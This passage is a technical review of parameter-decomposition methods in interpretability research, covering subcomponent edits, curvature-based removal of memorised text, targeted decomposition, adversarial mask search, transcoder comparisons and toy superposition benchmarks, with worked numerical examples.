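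The small average effect outside the label could also come from large effects on a few tokens. If the 0.002 nats came from 2 nats on one token in a thousand, the component would have another function, about as common as the labeled one and with twice the effect. Reading the tokens outside the label whose predictions worsen most will usually reveal that function.

### Rewriting an emoticon component

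Bushnaq and colleagues tested how specific one subcomponent was by giving it a new function. They tried to make their 67-million-parameter model complete all emoticons, such as ":)" and "=)", as a surprised face with the letter "o" for a mouth. Predicting "o" after every colon would not work, because colons have many other uses.

Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third of the model's four layers that are active on the opening characters of emoticons and little or not at all elsewhere, even on the same characters in other contexts. They chose one labelled "punctuation marks starting an emoticon" and left its reading vector v unchanged. They replaced its writing vector u with a vector pointing opposite to the unembedding row for "o", scaled by an adjustable strength α. They explain in a footnote that the direction has to be reversed because the subcomponent's overlap with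 its input is negative on emoticons, so the two minus signs cancel. The figure captions describe adding the new vector to u instead of replacing u, which would leave the original function partly in place.

The edit raised the probability of "o" as intended. To measure its side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues averaged the KL divergence between the original and edited models over two sets of tokens. The first set contains the 20 tokens on either side of each token where the subcomponent is causally important. The second contains tokens sampled from the whole data set where the subcomponent is not causally important.

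For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (LoRAs), which are trainable low-rank matrices that fine-tuning adds to existing weight matrices. They trained the LoRAs to produce "o" after the opening character while changing the predictions on nearby tokens as little as possible. They varied both α and the LoRAs' penalty for side effects to compare the methods over a range of strengths. LoRAs trained on 10 examples did better than the hand edit on the surrounding tokens but not on the whole data set. With 947 examples, the LoRAs did better on both.

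In a popular summary of the work, Goodfire, the company behind it, argues that subcomponents should allow clean, targeted changes if they have isolated the model's true mechanisms. But a clean change does not prove that a mechanism has been isolated. The larger LoRAs made a cleaner change without isolating any mechanism, because their training penalised side effects directly. The hand edit is better evidence about the label, since it was based on an interpretation of the subcomponent and was not trained to succeed.

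However, both averages depend on where the subcomponent is causally important, which may not be where emoticons occur. If it were also causally important on the colon in "10:30", a prediction of "o" there would count as a success. An independent rule for recognising emoticons would avoid this problem. Including the 20 tokens before each emoticon also makes the test easier to pass. A language model predicts each token only from the ones before it, so a change at the emoticon cannot affect earlier predictions. Those change only if the subcomponent was already active, so including them could roughly halve the average.

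Bushnaq and colleagues call the investigation very preliminary and the example "cherry picked". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted exclusively to them, and they used the first interpretable edit they tried. They suspect that some side effects arise because the final layer also reads the new vector. The experiment shows that a specific edit of this kind is possible, but finding out how often it is possible would require testing a random sample of subcomponents.

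### Removing directions of low curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed a large set of directions at once and measured many different abilities. They associate these directions with memorisation, the word-for-word recitation of training text. The directions come from K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an approximation to the Fisher matrix that takes little compute.

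For one token and one weight matrix W, let a be the activation that enters the matrix and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient with respect to W is gaᵀ, so the average curvature along a rank-one direction uvᵀ is

E[(u·g)² (v·a)²].

K-FAC approximates the curvature along uvᵀ as the product of two averages, E[(u·g)²] × E[(v·a)²], which require only the matrices G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ]. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, this product is λμ.

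Merullo and colleagues estimated G and A from about 20 million tokens. Pairing every u with every v gives as many components as W has entries, and the amount of W along each component is uᵀWv. They ranked the components by λμ, kept the highest-ranked ones until they accounted for a chosen fraction of the total curvature, and removed the rest. For example, if G has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. These sum to 20, so keeping 60% of the curvature means keeping only the first component.

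According to Merullo and colleagues, each memorised passage is sensitive to different directions, and a direction that matters to only a few texts has little curvature on average. Memorisation can therefore appear at the bottom of the ranking, even though earlier research had linked memorised examples to high curvature.

The approximation can lower the value for rarely used directions even further. Suppose that v·a is 10 and u·g is 1 on 1% of tokens, and both are zero on the rest. The true average of (v·a)²(u·g)² is 0.01 × 100 × 1 = 1. K-FAC averages the two squares separately, which gives 1 and 0.01, and multiplies them to get 0.01, a hundredth of the true value.

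In the main experiment, Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in each of three late layers. To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could recite the last eight tokens of historical quotations. The table compares their edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to remove. All scores are percentages.

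| Test | Original | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia, with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
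| Computer science questions | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 |

The K-FAC edit nearly eliminated exact recitation of training text and left most logical reasoning intact, but it seriously damaged arithmetic. General damage to the model does not explain this pattern, because BalancedSubnet raised perplexity on ordinary text slightly more (from 19.04 to 23.59, compared with 22.84 for the K-FAC edit) but harmed arithmetic much less.

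The rise in perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84 is an increase in loss of about 0.18 nats per token, and the base-rate calculation applies here too. If memorised passages made up 1% of all text, the edit would have to raise the loss by an average of about 9 nats per memorised token for half of the damage to fall on them. That increase is close to the 11.5-nat loss from guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens, so most of the damage probably falls on text that the model has not memorised.

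The evidence that K-FAC components are better units than singular components is mixed. In the 7B model, removing low-ranked singular components worked about as well as K-FAC, leaving recitation at 3.0% for training text and 17.5% for quotations, with a perplexity of 22.49. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on quotations in a 1B model, where recitation was 27.7% with K-FAC and 39.6% with singular components. Ranking the K-FAC components does not require examples of memorised text, but Merullo and colleagues did use such examples to choose which layers to edit.

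### Is "memorisation" the right label?

The recitation scores make the edit look more specific than it is, because an exact match requires 48 correct tokens in a row. If the edited model got each token right with an independent probability of 93%, it would complete only 0.93⁴⁸, or about 3%, of the passages. A drop from near certainty to 93% per token would therefore look like a near-total loss of recitation. The actual changes were larger, since the average continuation differed from the original by about 70% of its length, measured in inserted, deleted or substituted tokens. But one early mistake can cause many later ones, so the recitation scores are still hard to compare with scores on questions that need a single answer.

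The components also respond to text that the model has not memorised. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, activity along the lowest-ranked half of the eigenvectors was 23% higher on memorised text than on other text, while activity along the top tenth was 26% higher on the other text. These differences are a matter of degree, so there is no sharp boundary between directions for memorisation and directions for everything else.

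The edit also leaves some of what the model has memorised intact. The edited model can still continue the preamble to the United States Constitution, but no longer correctly continues "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*. Similarly, its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while its accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. Merullo and colleagues connect this difference in accuracy to how often the facts appear in training data, though their ordering of the facts is only a rough guide to frequency and comes from a related model with different training data.

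"Rarely used" fits these results better than "memorised". But it is less informative, because the ranking selects directions with low average curvature, and directions that matter on only a few inputs tend to have low average curvature by construction.

Arithmetic is the hardest case to label. In one word problem, the original and edited models wrote identical reasoning up to the final sum, 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260 and the edited one 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised individual arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation may depend on narrowly used directions. They also say that some low-curvature directions may be part of sophisticated structure rather than memorised patterns.

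OLMo's training data is open, so researchers could search it for the test sums. If the model memorised individual sums, the edit should mainly reduce accuracy on those that appear in the data, and the original model should do poorly on the others. If the model uses a general procedure that depends on narrow directions, the edit should reduce accuracy on both groups.

"Memorisation" is a safer label for the image classifiers in the same study, because removing what they had memorised did no overall harm to their accuracy on other images. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the training images, which a network can reproduce only by memorising them. After their edit, the network gave the memorised label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

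### Decomposing only the weights behind chosen inputs

Merullo and colleagues ranked directions and then tested them for side effects. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead make low side effects part of the search for components. Their method, targeted parameter decomposition, looks only for subcomponents that process a chosen set of inputs, called the target data.

Running an ordinary decomposition on the target data alone gives poor results because those inputs leave much of each subcomponent undetermined. For example, if every target activation is a multiple of (1, 0), the reading vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) behave identically on the target data. But the activation (0, 1) has an overlap of 0 with the first vector and 5 with the second.

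Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on general text as well. A catch-all component holds the part of the weights that the subcomponents do not cover. Training leaves this component in place on general text but ablates it on target data, so there the subcomponents have to reproduce the network's output without it. Training also penalises the number of active subcomponents on both kinds of text, which favours subcomponents that are rarely active outside the target data.

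One experiment used two prompts as target data, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". In a transformer with 12 blocks, the method found 248 subcomponents. Some mattered for only one prompt and others for both. Ablating those specific to one prompt destroyed the model's ability to complete it, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. Subcomponents from an ordinary decomposition of the same two prompts all had heavy side effects when ablated.

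A bound of 0.01 does not show how much of the damage falls on the inputs the label names. If one of these prompts occurred once in 100,000 tokens and the ablation did 10 nats of damage there, that damage would average 0.0001 nats over all text. Most of the damage would fall on the prompt only if the average divergence elsewhere were below 0.0001 nats.

For single subcomponents, Vigouroux and Sharkey report the 99th percentile of the divergence over more than 100,000 tokens and call it the "worst-case" value. But 1% of the tokens could have larger divergences, so a separate function that appears on one token in 200 could go unnoticed.

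Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the writing vectors of subcomponents specific to each prompt. The edited model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". On most other tokens the divergence stayed below 0.1, even at positions where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" in unrelated contexts. These positions are good near misses, because an edit that exchanged the two tokens everywhere would fail on them. The swap is also a harder test than ablation, since the decomposition's training does not reward it. They chose two pairs of subcomponents in advance and attempted the swap only on those. They note that short, fixed sequences like these are relatively easy to edit.

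For a broader target, they took all the code in CSS (the language that sets the appearance of web pages) from a large body of text and removed the comments. They applied the method to the same four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. It used about 7% of the full decomposition's computation and returned 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 for the whole model.

A submodel made only of these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. On English, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly. Even a divergence of 0.6 is substantial. If the original model gave the next token a probability of 1, a divergence of 0.6 would mean the submodel gave that token a probability of only about 55%.

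The submodel's failure on English shows only that its subcomponents are not sufficient for English, which is unsurprising after removing most of the model. It does not show that they are specific to CSS. Many are also active on other text, so Vigouroux and Sharkey could not remove CSS ability by ablating all 1,638. Instead, they shortlisted subcomponents that are often active on CSS but rarely on general text, and inspected those by hand. One is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, which is a useful comparison because the two inputs are similar.

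Ablating three of these subcomponents one at a time made predictions on CSS worse and left those on other languages about the same. This result is less surprising because the selection rule had already excluded subcomponents that are often active outside CSS. A harder test would use text that resembles CSS more closely than Python does, such as Sass, a stylesheet language that extends CSS.

The choice of target data also affects what counts as one component. The method may merge two subcomponents in the same matrix if they are always active together, in fixed proportions, on the target data. In the four-layer model, it found 77 subcomponents for the numpy and pandas prompts, while the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. A merged component can have a very specific effect on the target data and still combine pieces that act separately on other text.

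The catch-all can also hide a second mechanism that does the same job. Vigouroux and Sharkey test for this by ablating a subcomponent in both the full model and the submodel. If the damage is much smaller in the full model, something outside the submodel is probably compensating. They tried this on a toy network they had trained to learn the same copying task in two separate layers, and found that the decomposition had missed many of the duplicate parts. They found no sign of missing parts for the numpy and pandas prompts, but did find preliminary evidence that the CSS decomposition had left some redundant mechanisms in the catch-all.

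## Removing many components together, at random and by adversarial search

Researchers who split all of a network's weights into components claim that, on any given input, a few components produce the output and the thousands of others don't matter. Neither removing the others one at a time nor removing them all at once can establish this.

### Why every combination matters

Suppose that, on some input, component A adds 3 to a score, component B subtracts 3, and the rest of the network contributes 5. The score is 5 with both components in place and 5 with both removed, so the pair looks irrelevant. But removing only A lowers the score to 2, and removing only B raises it to 8. Redundant components have the opposite problem, because the score suffers only when both are removed.

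Bushnaq and colleagues cover both cases by requiring that every subset of components containing the important ones reproduce the network's output. Under this rule, A and B both count as important, and so does at least one member of any redundant pair.

To show why the rule has to be so strict, they describe a deliberately useless decomposition. It has one component θₓ for each training example x, chosen so that replacing all the weights with θₓ gives the network's output on x. Each θₓ is labeled important on x and unimportant on every other example. A final component, equal to the original weights minus all the θₓ, is labeled unimportant everywhere. The components sum to the original weights, and each training example needs only one of them to reproduce the network's output exactly. But this decomposition is a lookup table that anyone could build from the network's outputs alone, so it doesn't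 explain how the network computes them, and it doesn't cover new examples.

We can see how the rule excludes such a table in a very small network with weights w = (2, 3) and output w·x.

| Input | Output | Invented component |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 | (5, 0) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) |

The invented components sum to (6, 0), so the leftover component is (−4, 3). On the input (1, 1), keeping only (5, 0) gives the correct output of 5, and so does keeping all four components. But the table fails on combinations between these two extremes. Keeping (5, 0) and (−1, 0) gives 4, and keeping (5, 0) and (2, 0) gives 7.

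Splitting w into (2, 0) and (0, 3) passes. On the input (1, 0), the component (0, 3) contributes nothing at any strength, so it is unimportant there. On the other two inputs, both components are important, so neither can be removed.

Bushnaq and colleagues want the rule mainly so that explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of the network. If one set of components explains one input and another set explains a second input, the two sets together should give the right output on both. In the lookup table, the components (5, 0) and (−1, 0) together give 4 on each of the first two inputs, where the correct outputs are 5 and −1.

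### From attributions to random masks

Braun and colleagues published the first method in this line in January 2025. It estimated each component's contribution to an output from gradients, kept the k components with the largest estimates, and ran the network again with only those. Training pushed the second output towards the original. The method therefore tested only one combination per input, with k components fully present and the rest absent. With k = 1, the training loss on the second output would not penalise a lookup table, provided the estimates picked the right entry.

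*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, from later in 2025, lists two practical problems with this method besides its memory cost. First, the researcher had to choose k in advance, and the method found the right mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings. Second, gradient estimates often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

The newer method's subcomponents take little memory because they are rank-one. A 768-by-3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but storing a rank-one subcomponent of it takes only 3,840 numbers.

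In place of gradients and k, the method trains a function to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input. During training, it multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. With g = 1 the mask is always 1, so the subcomponent stays intact. With g = 0 the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. With g = 0.25 and r = 0.4, it is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55. The masked subcomponents then replace the original weights, and training reduces the distance between the masked and original outputs (the KL divergence, for a language model).

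Setting every g to 1 would make that distance small without identifying anything, so training also penalises high values of g. The balance between this penalty and the error now determines how many subcomponents are in use, so researchers no longer have to guess the number beforehand. Because r changes at every step, training samples the intermediate combinations that the 2025 attribution method did not cover.

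But random sampling rarely puts many subcomponents near full strength or full removal at once. Suppose the output breaks only if 20 particular subcomponents are each within 0.1 of one of these extremes, in one particular pattern. Independent random masks would produce that pattern about once in 10²⁰ attempts. In practice, when Bushnaq and colleagues trained on a language model with random masks alone, a deliberate search could find permitted masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

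### Searching for the worst combination

Their 2026 method adds that search to the training. The search starts from a set of r values, computes how a slight change in each would affect the KL divergence, and moves each value in the direction that increases the divergence. It then resets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and repeats these steps. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents the search as a stress test of both the subcomponents and the network that predicts which of them matter.

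Starting a new search for every batch of text would take a lot of compute, so during training Bushnaq and colleagues keep one set of r values from batch to batch and improve it three times per batch. Because this search could get stuck at a poor set of values and make the test look easy, they start with fresh values and take more steps for evaluation. They also keep the random masks, with equal weight in the training objective, because the search alone can stall training early on and can sacrifice typical performance for the worst case.

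The method also adds a leftover piece to make up any difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. This piece always has a causal importance of zero, so the search may remove any amount of it. If any computation is hidden there, removing the piece should therefore cause an error.

Training also includes a new penalty on subcomponents that are important too often. If two unrelated mechanisms share one subcomponent, each using it on 50 different tokens, splitting it in two doesn't reduce the ordinary penalty on importance, because the total number of uses is still 100. The new penalty multiplies each subcomponent's number of uses by log₂(1 + the number of uses). This comes to about 666 for the shared subcomponent and about 567 in total for the two separate ones, so training favours the split.

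In the targeted decomposition described in the last section, Vigouroux and Sharkey search for the most damaging masks only on the chosen inputs and use only random masks on all other text. Their training therefore gives less protection against rare, damaging combinations outside the chosen inputs, and a claim of negligible side effects depends on that protection.

### Results on a language model

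Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to 24 weight matrices in their 67-million-parameter model, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still alive after training, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. At any one position in a text, an average of 205 subcomponents have a causal importance above zero, which is 2.1% of the live ones, or eight or nine per matrix. Each matrix can have a rank as high as 768.

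The model's loss on new text is 2.71. The table shows the loss after replacing the weights with masked subcomponents and omitting the leftover pieces. The last column shows what share of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
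| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each mask equal to g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 205 subcomponents per position give a loss of 2.94, so they leave out something that the model uses. The model needed most of its training to close the gap between this loss and its own, though the gap looks small. Bushnaq and colleagues compare these shares with a sparse autoencoder that replaced one layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10%, but caution that the two models may not have used their training compute equally efficiently.

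The number 205 also depends on the network that selects subcomponents by predicting their causal importance. That network has eight layers and, going by its stated dimensions, about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it describes. It reads the whole text at once, including tokens after the position in question, since a subcomponent at one position may matter only because a later position attends to it. But a large network that has seen the next word could, in principle, help produce the right prediction just by choosing which subcomponents to keep. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily get almost perfect results in the rows that keep only the important subcomponents if they trained for them directly, and that this would not mean the decomposition had captured more of the model. They therefore treat the loss under adversarial masks as their most important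 measure.

To measure it, they searched for masks that did the most damage across 128 sequences of 512 tokens.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model gave one next token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the masked model gave that token a probability of about 44%. Text generated under 20-step masks still makes some sense. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 from the original. The divergences at 160 and 320 steps are far higher, so the masked model is confidently wrong. These masks change only the leftover pieces and subcomponents that are supposed to be at least partly removable.

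This decomposition therefore does not meet the condition that the network should behave normally under any permitted ablation. Goodfire lists similar conditions and concludes that pieces which meet them are real computational structure, but these pieces meet this one only when the adversarial search is short. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they suspect that much higher robustness is possible.

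The test also never removes a subcomponent with g = 1, because its mask is always 1. Two subcomponents that help the model attend to recent tokens are causally important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. If two mechanisms were both in use at every position, the test could not show whether the method had separated them correctly.

### Six subcomponents or 150

A single prediction shows the difference between the kinds of mask most easily. In "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and searched for the fewest that would keep this prediction likely. They needed six when they just removed all the others, and 150 when they also required the prediction to stay likely under random and adversarial masks. The table gives the probability of "her" for both sets.

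| What happens to the other subcomponents | 6 kept | 150 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Strengths found by search | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six components carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next position, and the other two detect the verb "lost" and raise the scores of pronouns. The six also work for "The lady lost her crown", where "her" gets 0.895 when only they remain, but 0.275 under random masks. A researcher whose only test was to remove all the other components would probably find this circuit convincing enough to publish.

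But the six components give "her" a much higher probability than the whole model does, which is a warning sign. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress the other pathways, which would predict different words. Choosing a set with random masks doesn't protect it against adversarial search. One set chosen this way had 14 components, and a four-step search still pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005.

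They think the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by learning which parts to keep, because this research seldom uses an adversary. For example, *Beyond Components* learned masks for GPT-2, and each set of masks tests only one of very many combinations.

With the set of 150, the probability of "her" still falls to 0.443 under search. Without search it rises to 1.000, because the objective rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match to the model's 0.586. A circuit that explained the model's prediction would also have to explain why that probability is only 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues mention an alternative objective that would suit this purpose better because it matches the full distribution of predictions.

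The search on a single prompt could also be unfair to small circuits, because it can fit the masks to accidental features of that prompt. To limit this, the search controlled only the subcomponents that the full decomposition had already marked as active on the prompt, and the others received random strengths.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their subcomponents with transcoders. They replaced all four MLP layers of their model with either transcoders or the active subcomponents, and measured the rise in loss. For a given number of active pieces, subcomponents raised the loss less, whether they counted active pieces per matrix, per layer or by the number of weights involved.

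However, the test measured the model's final output, which the subcomponents had been trained to preserve, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce each layer's activations. The subcomponents' advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the final output as well.

The transcoders then had a different weakness. A replaced layer makes small errors that change the next layer's input. One can train transcoders with these errors passed on, give each transcoder the original model's clean input, or replace only one layer at a time. A transcoder that had learned its layer's function should do about equally well in all three settings. The table shows the rise in loss for transcoders that each replace one layer. The range for subcomponents counts every subcomponent with a causal importance above zero.

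| Replacement | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, with errors passed on |
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, on clean inputs |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, all four together |
| Subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders trained with errors passed on had apparently learned to correct each other's mistakes, which the original layers do not do. The subcomponents are not the best by a clear margin in any of the three settings, but they are about equally good in all of them.

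This is decent evidence that subcomponents don't depend on a particular arrangement of errors. It is weaker evidence that they are the network's true parts, because the comparison somewhat favoured them. Each step of the subcomponents' training masked a random selection of weight matrices, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that this covers patterns similar to both clean and error-carrying inputs. The subcomponents were in effect trained for all three test settings, while each transcoder was trained for only one. Transcoders trained on a mixture of the three settings would make a better comparison.

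### Whether extra capacity splits the components

Larger transcoders tend to divide one broad unit into several narrow ones, a problem called feature splitting. In the extreme, each training example gets its own unit, and the transcoder becomes a lookup table.

The requirement to allow any combination should prevent this in subcomponents. Suppose a mechanism adds 3 to a score, and a decomposition replaces it with five copies that each add 3, plus a leftover piece that subtracts 12 to keep the total at 3. If only one copy counts as important on each input, removing everything else gives the correct 3. But a search can keep all five copies and remove the leftover piece, which gives 15, or keep one copy and the leftover piece, which gives −9. Even random masks have a root-mean-square error of about 4.

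To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. The number in use, counted as those active at least once in a million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. For transcoders, the number of units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

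They also compared small and large versions of each method, counting two pieces as a match if their output vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the units in a small transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in a transcoder eight times the size. With the same eightfold difference in capacity, 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one match.

The flat count is the stronger of these results. A piece without several matches may have exactly one or none, and the 2.7% doesn't distinguish between these cases. Even at equal capacity, the closest matches between subcomponents from different random seeds have an average similarity of only about 0.48 for output vectors, so many subcomponents may have no match by this standard. Reporting the shares with zero, one and several matches would separate the two cases.

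Earlier evidence to the contrary came from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, where subcomponents split when the penalty on causal importance was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of this splitting to a detail of the training code that let causal importance, and therefore the masks, fall slightly below zero. The splitting largely disappeared once they prevented negative masks.

### How much robustness to demand

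The decomposition withstands 20 steps of adversarial search but not 320, so whether it passes depends on how hard the test should be. An easy test accepts lookup tables, but Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the hardest possible test would reject decompositions that most people would accept.

Their argument concerns networks that store more mechanisms than they have neurons. The mechanisms overlap slightly, so unused ones add a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 unused mechanisms each add or subtract 0.001 from a score, with random signs. Together they typically shift the score by about 0.1, which is harmless. With random masks, the shift stays about that small. But an adversarial search can find a mask that keeps the roughly 5,000 positive contributions and removes the negative ones, which shifts the score by about 5. The decomposition would then fail the adversarial test, even though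 it correctly identifies which mechanisms the network is using.

Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this problem in evaluation by using the same r values for every sequence in a batch. The noise has different signs on different inputs, so a mask tuned to one input should have little effect on the others. In the example above, if the noise were independent across 128 inputs, the best shared mask would shift the average score by only about 0.35. A real flaw in the decomposition would still show up, because it would do damage on many inputs at once.

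Some of the strictness also comes from testing subcomponents separately when they belong together. If a mechanism needs two subcomponents that always work as a pair, a researcher would only remove both, but the adversarial search can remove one and keep the other. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this affects their results.

The collapse at 320 steps may therefore be noise, although the evaluation used shared masks, which are supposed to prevent that. The search still adjusts tens of thousands of r values using only 128 sequences, and a small disturbance in an early layer can grow in later ones. Applying the masks found on one batch, unchanged, to new text could separate the explanations. If the divergence stays near 40, the flaw is systematic. If it falls to the level of random masks, the search was mostly fitting noise.

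Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which ablations people will want to perform, and on which inputs. If the damaging combinations are so rare that nobody is likely to choose one, the lack of complete robustness may not matter. For example, someone might erase some of the model's knowledge by removing the subcomponents that are important only in texts about biology. That choice is unrelated to the noise on a cookery text, so it is unlikely to match a mask that ruins the model's predictions there. *Weights Read and Write Features* also emphasizes editing, and describes the permitted masks as changes that should leave the model's performance intact.

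This is a sensible standard for edits that people choose by reading labels, but the published tests don't check whether it is met. Random masks would almost never remove every biology subcomponent while keeping everything else at full strength, and the adversarial search looks for more damaging combinations. A direct test would remove all the subcomponents under one label, measure the divergence on text where none of them is important, and repeat this for many labels. The emoticon edit described earlier isn't such a test, because it changed only one subcomponent.

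A researcher could also test directly whether explanations add up by keeping the subcomponents that are important for either of two inputs, removing everything else, and checking whether the outputs on both inputs are still right. Repeating this with three inputs, then ten, would show how many explanations can be combined before they fail. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar proposal, that future searches concentrate on combinations of subcomponents that are important for other inputs in the same batch. They say it is currently unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for explanations to combine in this way.

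The practical standard fails when an algorithm chooses the ablation. The six-subcomponent circuit for "her" came from an ordinary attempt to find a small explanation, but the optimisation still found a combination that raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895. Similar circuits often approached 100% accuracy. Any method that adjusts masks to improve a score, whether to isolate a circuit or to erase a skill, will tend to find combinations where the decomposition is unreliable, because some of those combinations score very well. Researchers can reasonably rely on the 20-step result when they remove a few subcomponents by hand, but if they optimise over thousands, they need a decomposition that remains accurate under a search at least as thorough as their own.

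## Tests on networks whose mechanisms are known

When a decomposition fails a long adversarial search, its components may be wrong, or the search may have exploited noise. Nobody has a list of a language model's true components to settle the question, but researchers can build or train small networks whose mechanisms they know. They run a decomposition method on such a network and count the mechanisms it finds, the ones it misses, and the ones it reports that don't exist. Unlike checking whether a component has a readable label, this compares the method's output with a known answer.

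Researchers can be sure of a network's mechanisms if they set the weights by hand. More often, they train the network on a task that seems to have only one sensible solution, so the "known" mechanisms are partly inferred. In one important case, that inference was probably wrong.

### Five features in two dimensions

The usual starting point is a network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, with the formula

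x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each input x has five entries, called features, most of which are zero. The matrix W maps these five numbers to two, and the network is trained to reconstruct the five from the two. After training, the five columns of W often form the corners of a regular pentagon.

Suppose each column has length 1.2 and every entry of b is −0.45. If the first feature is 1 and the others are 0, then WᵀWx is 1.44 for the first feature, about 0.44 for its two neighbours and about −1.2 for the other two. Adding b and applying the ReLU gives 0.99 for the first feature and zero for the rest. Setting the other four columns of W to zero gives exactly the same output, so the network needs only the first column for this input.

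Braun and colleagues therefore treat the columns of W as the true mechanisms. Each mechanism is a rank-one matrix that contains one column of W and zeros elsewhere, and the five matrices sum to W. An SVD of W could not recover them, because a matrix with two rows has at most two singular components. If the columns form an exact pentagon, the two singular values are also equal, so the directions of those two components are arbitrary.

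Braun and colleagues score a decomposition by matching each column of W to the learned component whose corresponding column has the highest cosine similarity to it. They average these similarities, and also average the ratios of the learned column's length to the true column's length. The table gives their results and those of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which replaced gradient estimates with random masks. The last row is for a variant of the network, described below.

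| Network | True pieces | Braun and colleagues: similarity, length | *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*: similarity, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | 7 | not recovered | 1.000, 0.992 |

The earlier method got the directions right but made the components 7 to 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect this happened because the penalty that keeps components simple conflicts with the requirement to reproduce the output. They also describe training on the smallest network as very brittle. It worked only after they changed how they calculated the attributions, and the change did not help on other networks.

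These scores are easier to achieve than they look. A single component equal to the whole of W would score a perfect 1 on both similarity and length without separating anything. In two dimensions, even 20 random components would have an average similarity of about 0.98. The 40-feature network is a harder test, because 200 random components would typically reach only about 0.75.

The number of components is more convincing evidence. The stochastic method had 20 subcomponents available for the five-feature network. Five of them each learned one column of W and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing, so the method recovered all five mechanisms without adding spurious ones.

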